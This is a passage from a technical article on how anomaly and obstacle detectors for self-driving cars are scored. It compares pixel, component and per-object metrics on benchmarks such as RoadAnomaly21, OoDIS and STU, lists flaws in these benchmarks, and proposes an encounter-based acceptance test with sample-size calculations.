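A true component counts as found if its sIoU exceeds a limit $\tau$, and as missed otherwise. A predicted component counts as false if its PPV is $\tau$ or less. With $TP$ found, $FN$ missed and $FP$ false components, the component F1 is

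$$F_1(\tau)=\frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP+FN+FP}$$

Chan and colleagues calculate it for eleven limits from 0.25 to 0.75 and report the average.

In the three-object image, the largest object has an sIoU of 0.95 and the other two have 0. That counts as one object found, two objects missed and two false components, so F1 is 2/(2 + 2 + 2), or 0.33, at every limit. The pixel F1 of the same prediction is 0.93.

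A size filter that discards predicted components under 500 pixels would remove the two false patches and raise the component F1 to 0.50 without detecting any more objects. It would also prevent the detector from ever reporting the two smaller objects.

Real detectors show the same gap between the measures. In the 2021 tests on RoadAnomaly21, maximised entropy had an AuPRC of 85.5% but a mean component F1 of 34.5%. Even at the most lenient limit, it missed 85 of the 262 true components and reported 413 false ones in 100 images.

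| Method | Test set | AuPRC | Mean component F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Road inpainting | RoadObstacle21 | 52.6% | 40.2% |
| SynBoost | RoadObstacle21 | 70.3% | 40.4% |
| RbA | RoadAnomaly21 | 90.9% | 46.8% |
| RbA with OoDDINO | RoadAnomaly21 | 85.6% | 54.9% |

SynBoost separates pixels much better than road inpainting, but the two are equally good at finding components. The last two rows come from *OoDDINO*, which adds an object detector to an existing method and sets separate thresholds inside and outside the detected boxes. Applying OoDDINO to RbA lowered the AuPRC but raised the component F1, so a developer who looked only at AuPRC would have rejected the change.

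(The same paper lists a component F1 of 28.7% for maximised entropy, against 34.5% in the original tests, and gives no reason. It is safer to compare F1 scores within one table than across papers.)

The component measures also have weaknesses. They require a tighter outline for small objects than for large ones. If a prediction extends two pixels too far on every side, a square object 100 pixels wide still gets an sIoU of 0.92, but the 15-pixel box gets 0.62 and counts as missed at the three strictest limits. That outline would still be adequate for braking. A prediction that covers only a fifth of a mattress also counts as a miss, even though it might have been enough to stop the car.

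### Separate objects and lidar points

Merging two sheep into one region is harmless if the car only has to stop, but not if it has to predict where each sheep will walk. *OoDIS* (Nekrasov, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) relabelled three existing test sets so that every object has its own outline and bounding box. In RoadAnomaly21, this turned 262 components into 739 objects, partly because some pictures show flocks of several dozen sheep.

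The main measure is average precision per object. The software ranks the predicted objects by confidence and counts a prediction as correct if its overlap with a true object exceeds a threshold. It then calculates the area under the precision-recall curve and averages this over ten thresholds from 50% to 95%. Every object counts equally, whatever its size.

UGainS had the best overall score of the three methods they tested, well ahead of Mask2Anomaly, but the results by object size give a different picture:

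| Object size | UGainS | Mask2Anomaly |
|---|---|---|
| Under 1,000 pixels | 8.5% | 1.3% |
| 1,000 to 10,000 pixels | 34.4% | 30.3% |
| Over 10,000 pixels | 17.4% | 32.2% |

Much of UGainS's lead comes from small objects, and Mask2Anomaly is clearly better at large ones. Both do badly in the size range that contains the 225-pixel box. The overall score weights every image equally, so RoadAnomaly21, on which UGainS scored 11.4%, contributes only 13% of it.

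For lidar, Nekrasov and colleagues reported two object measures on STU. Both start from the average overlap of the objects found. Panoptic quality multiplies this by an F1 score, which falls with every false object. Unknown quality multiplies it by recall and ignores false objects. The choice reverses the ranking of two simple methods:

| Method | Real objects found | False objects per 100 real ones | Panoptic quality | Unknown quality |
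|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum logit | 26% | about 2,300 | 1.8% | 21.7% |
| Ensemble of networks | 17% | about 200 | 8.8% | 14.2% |

The numbers of false objects can be calculated from the published scores. A measure that leaves out 2,300 false objects is no use for deciding whether a detector is reliable enough to trigger a car's brakes. But panoptic quality weights misses and false alarms equally, which is also doubtful for a car. Reporting the two kinds of error separately avoids this problem.

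### The main test sets

| Test set | Size | Source of the objects | What counts as unexpected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lost and Found | 1,203 images | Placed on German roads | Lost cargo and other objects on the road |
| Fishyscapes Static | 1,000 images | Pasted into Cityscapes images | The pasted objects |
| Fishyscapes Lost & Found | 275 images | Taken from Lost and Found | Objects outside the known classes |
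| RoadAnomaly21 | 100 images | Photographs from the web | Anything that fits none of the 19 classes |
| RoadObstacle21 | 327 images | Placed on Swiss and German roads | Anything surrounded by drivable road |
| OoDIS | 787 images | The three sets above, relabelled | Each object separately |
| STU | 8,022 lidar scans | Almost all placed on roads | Objects absent from the training data |

*Fishyscapes* (Blum, 2019) presents its two sets as a way to measure how well segmentation networks estimate their uncertainty. The original Lost and Found labels cover only the road and the objects on it. Fishyscapes adds labels for ordinary surroundings, so a false alarm on a building can count against a detector.

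OoDIS uses the 327 RoadObstacle21 images and adds the 85 taken at night or in extreme weather that Chan and colleagues had left out of their own experiments. STU has 51 test sequences and 19 validation sequences, recorded with a 128-beam lidar and eight cameras.

The labelling rules determine which mistakes a detector can make without penalty. In RoadAnomaly21, mountains, water and street lights belong to no Cityscapes class but are of little interest, so annotators marked them as void, which excludes them from the score. In RoadObstacle21, everything beyond the road is void, so a detector can flag every tree beside the road without losing points. A patch of road that looks different still counts as road, so flagging fresh asphalt lowers the score.

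STU's annotators left objects such as parking meters and utility boxes unlabelled because these occur in the training data without a class of their own. Nekrasov and colleagues also checked what their baseline detectors flagged for familiar objects that the annotators had missed, and excluded those too. This makes the test fairer to the detectors, though flagging a parking meter would still be a false alarm in a car.

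Collecting objects that turn up naturally is slow. Several hours of driving on public roads produced only two of STU's 70 sequences with anomalies, one of which shows a bucket on a highway. For the other 68, the team placed objects on quiet roads after checking that none of these objects appeared in the training data, even under catch-all labels such as "other object".

CODA, a set of 1,500 street scenes from 2022, instead uses rare objects found in existing driving recordings. These objects are more typical of real roads, but some, such as traffic cones and barriers, may also appear in a detector's training data, so CODA is less suitable as a test of unknown classes.

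### Which sets are nearly solved

The table lists the highest scores from the methods discussed so far. The public leaderboards accept new entries at any time, so they may already show higher scores.

| Test set | AuPRC over pixels or points | Object score |
|---|---|---|
| Fishyscapes Static | 98.0% (LARAD) | Not reported |
| RoadAnomaly21 | 96.6% (LARAD) | 56.1% component F1 (RPL with OoDDINO) |
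| RoadObstacle21 | 94.5% (RbA with OoDDINO) | 89.9% component F1 (the same) |
| Fishyscapes Lost & Found | 93.6% (PixOOD) | Not reported |
| OoDIS | Not used | 25.2% average precision per object (UGainS) |
| STU | 15.0% (LIDO) | 8.8% panoptic quality (ensemble) |

RoadObstacle21 is the closest to saturation, because detectors score high on both pixels and components. RoadAnomaly21 seems nearly solved by pixel scores, but component scores are still far from the maximum. OoDIS and STU leave much room for improvement, although the OoDIS scores come from the first tests in 2024 and newer detectors would probably do better.

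Random scores would give an average precision well below 0.1% on STU, because only a few dozen of the around 100,000 points in a scan belong to anomalies. Results also vary a lot between recordings. LIDO scored 27.5% on the validation sequences and 15.0% on the test sequences. Mosco and colleagues compared versions of LIDO on the validation set, which may explain part of the drop.

Small differences in score between the leading methods mean very little. *OoDDINO* gives two AuPRC figures for plain RPL on the obstacle track, 85.9% in the main comparison and 96.9% in the tests of its components, without explaining the difference. That 11-point gap is larger than the gaps between most of the leading methods.

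A detector with a nearly perfect score can still make visible errors. The best false positive rate on RoadObstacle21, at 95% recall, is 0.05%. In an average 1920 by 1080 image from that set, this means the detector wrongly marks about 400 road pixels as obstacle and correctly marks about 2,400 obstacle pixels. If the wrongly marked pixels form one compact patch in the lane, the car could brake for an obstacle that isn't there.

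Object size also affects detection on the obstacle track, where *OoDDINO* reports an average precision of 0.87 for its box detector on large objects and 0.47 on small ones.

### Flaws in the benchmarks

The default rule, which picks the threshold with the best pixel F1 on the test labels, favours large objects. Suppose that in the earlier three-object image, a lower threshold would also find 95% of the two small objects but enlarge the two false patches to 600 pixels each. The component F1 would rise from 0.33 to 0.75, but the pixel F1 would fall from 0.93 to 0.92, so the rule would keep the higher threshold and miss both small objects.

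Teams can avoid the default threshold by submitting their own object masks. The default threshold can make component F1 too high, because it is chosen using test labels that a deployed system would not have, or too low, because it is chosen for pixel-level rather than component-level scoring.

Many of the images are also near-duplicates. Lost and Found has 1,203 test images but only 13 scenes and nine types of object, because its makers took many frames from each video. *Towards Robustness of Neural Networks* (Basart, 2021) makes the same criticism, and notes that BDD-Anomaly has many more individual objects but only three anomalous categories. A detector that recognises one particular crate in Lost and Found may get credit for it in dozens of frames. RoadObstacle21 is more varied, with 31 types of object, but still has only eight scenes.

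Test sets made with a simulator, such as StreetHazards, can include hundreds of different objects. But a detector that works on rendered images may not work on real ones.

Inconsistent labels are another problem. Of the 1,203 Lost and Found images, 1,043 remain after removing those that label children or bicycles as anomalies and those with invalid labels. Results on the full set are not directly comparable with results on the filtered set, even if papers call both Lost and Found. Huang and colleagues found that inconsistent or insufficient annotation recurred across the 78 road-scene datasets they surveyed.

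Outlier data can also include the same kinds of objects as the test set. OoDIS explicitly allows training with COCO, although both COCO and RoadAnomaly21 contain cows and sheep. Keeping the test labels private, as Chan and colleagues do, prevents developers from tuning on them but doesn't remove this overlap. A developer can measure the overlap's effect by removing one category from the outlier data, retraining, and testing on that category alone.

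Large pretrained models raise a similar problem, and removing a category from them is impractical. Pretraining does not guarantee success, though. *OoDDINO* builds on Grounding DINO, a detector that finds objects from text descriptions. Using Grounding DINO's boxes directly to filter RPL's scores lowered AuPRC on the anomaly track from 88.6% to 75.5%. Adapting either the detector or the thresholds brought it back to about 89%, and adapting both raised it to 92.1%.

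For a car, the scores' most serious flaw is that they don't account for distance or time. STU labels anomalies up to 150 m away, but the published scores count only those within 50 m and with at least five lidar points. Nekrasov and colleagues chose 50 m because the training data has no labels beyond it. A car travelling at 30 m/s (108 km/h) needs about 79 m to stop, so even a perfect score on STU would not show that it could detect an anomaly in time to stop.

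The image benchmarks score each frame separately, although a car approaches an object over many frames. Suppose a car travels at 20 m/s, records ten frames a second and needs 39 m to stop. Two detectors each find a box in 10 of the 20 frames recorded between 60 m and 22 m from it, and the car confirms an object after three detections in five frames.

| Detector | Frames with a detection | Object confirmed at | Can the car stop? |
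|---|---|---|---|
| A | Every second frame from 60 m | 52 m | Yes |
| B | Every frame from 40 m, none before | 36 m | No |

Both have a recall of 50% per frame. A test that counts frames ranks them equally, and a test that counts collisions does not.

### An acceptance test

Chan and colleagues warn that their benchmark cannot be used to show that a detector is fit for real-world deployment, and that it is far too small to represent every type of anomaly. A developer who wants to put a detector on the road, or a buyer who wants to check one, needs a test of the complete system. The test should be scored by encounter, meaning one approach to one object. The system passes an encounter if it confirms the object while the car can still stop or steer clear. Otherwise the encounter counts as a miss, even if the system outlines the object accurately a second later.

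1. **Freeze the system.** The developer fixes the anomaly threshold, the size filter, the tracking rule and the software version before the test, using other recordings. Anyone who adjusts the threshold afterwards has to start again with new encounters.
2. **Write down what counts as a pass.** For each speed, the testers calculate the distance by which the system must have confirmed the object, including the processing delay. They also decide how many encounters to run and how many misses to allow.
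3. **Vary the objects.** The list should include low, thin, soft and road-coloured objects, such as a grey tarpaulin, a chain and a strip of tyre. Some should look nothing like the outlier data, and someone outside the development team should choose them.
4. **Vary the conditions.** The testers spread the encounters over distances and speeds, day and night, sun and rain, and the road surfaces where the car will operate. A random draw of combinations prevents them from always putting the hard object on the easy road.
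5. **Drive without placed objects.** On ordinary trips, the testers count false alarms per hour or per kilometre, and record separately how many caused hard braking. The anomaly benchmarks cannot supply this figure, since every RoadAnomaly21 image contains an anomaly.
6. **Test the known classes.** The same runs should include pedestrians, cyclists and stopped cars, using dummies where necessary.

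The STU recordings are a practical model for placing objects safely. The team used four people on a quiet road: a driver, someone to place the objects and a spotter at each end. If a spotter reported an approaching vehicle, the team stopped recording and removed the object immediately. The car drove at no more than 50 km/h, so tests at motorway speed would need a closed track.

Testing the known classes matters because a new camera or region can change how familiar things look. In example pictures from other sensors and places, Laskar (2025) observed that both PixOOD and RbA flagged known classes as anomalies. Such changes can also make a network worse at segmenting the known classes. A lidar network that Nekrasov and colleagues trained only on an older dataset scored a panoptic quality of 61.9% on that dataset and 42.8% on their own recordings of ordinary streets. Adding recordings from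 a similar vehicle to the training data raised the second figure to 52.7%.

The number of encounters a test needs depends on the miss rate it should rule out. If the true miss rate is $p$, the chance of no misses in $n$ independent encounters is $(1-p)^n$. With $p=0.01$, this chance drops below 5% at 299 encounters, so about 300 encounters without a miss support a miss rate below 1% at 95% confidence. A similar calculation applies to false alarms, with kilometres in place of encounters.

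| Failures during the test | Encounters needed to support a miss rate below 1% | Distance needed to support under one false alarm per 1,000 km |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 3,000 km |
| 1 | 473 | 4,740 km |
| 2 | 628 | 6,300 km |

Covering 3,000 kilometres at 20 m/s takes about 42 hours. The testers have to choose a row in advance, because if they start with 299 encounters and add more after each miss until the results pass, the confidence is lower than 95%.

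Independence is the hardest condition to meet. If testers drive past each of 30 objects ten times, and the detector either always finds a given object or always misses it, the 300 encounters provide no more information than 30. Thirty encounters without a miss support only a miss rate below about 10%. The same limit applies to any part of the test, such as night driving, that includes only 30 of the 300 encounters.

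The result also holds only for the mix of objects and conditions in the test. A test with three hundred different cardboard boxes in sunshine would satisfy the formula, but the system might still miss every tarpaulin. A developer should publish the misses by object type, distance and light along with the total. If the total combines misses at different speeds, the developer should say so, because a miss at 100 km/h has very different consequences from one at walking pace.

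A fixed camera needs the same test in different units. The testers leave objects in the lane at various hours, and the system passes if it raises an alarm within a set time and keeps the object on record until someone removes it. If the system absorbs the object into its background before then, that counts as a miss, which a score over single frames may not reveal. Counting false alarms per camera per day shows whether an operator can cope with them. For a robot that compares visits, the test should include added, replaced and removed objects, and several visits when nothing has changed.

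If the system fails, the developer will study the misses and correct the system. The same objects on the same roads then no longer make a fair test, because the correction may work only for those objects and roads. The testers need to keep enough unused objects and locations for another test.
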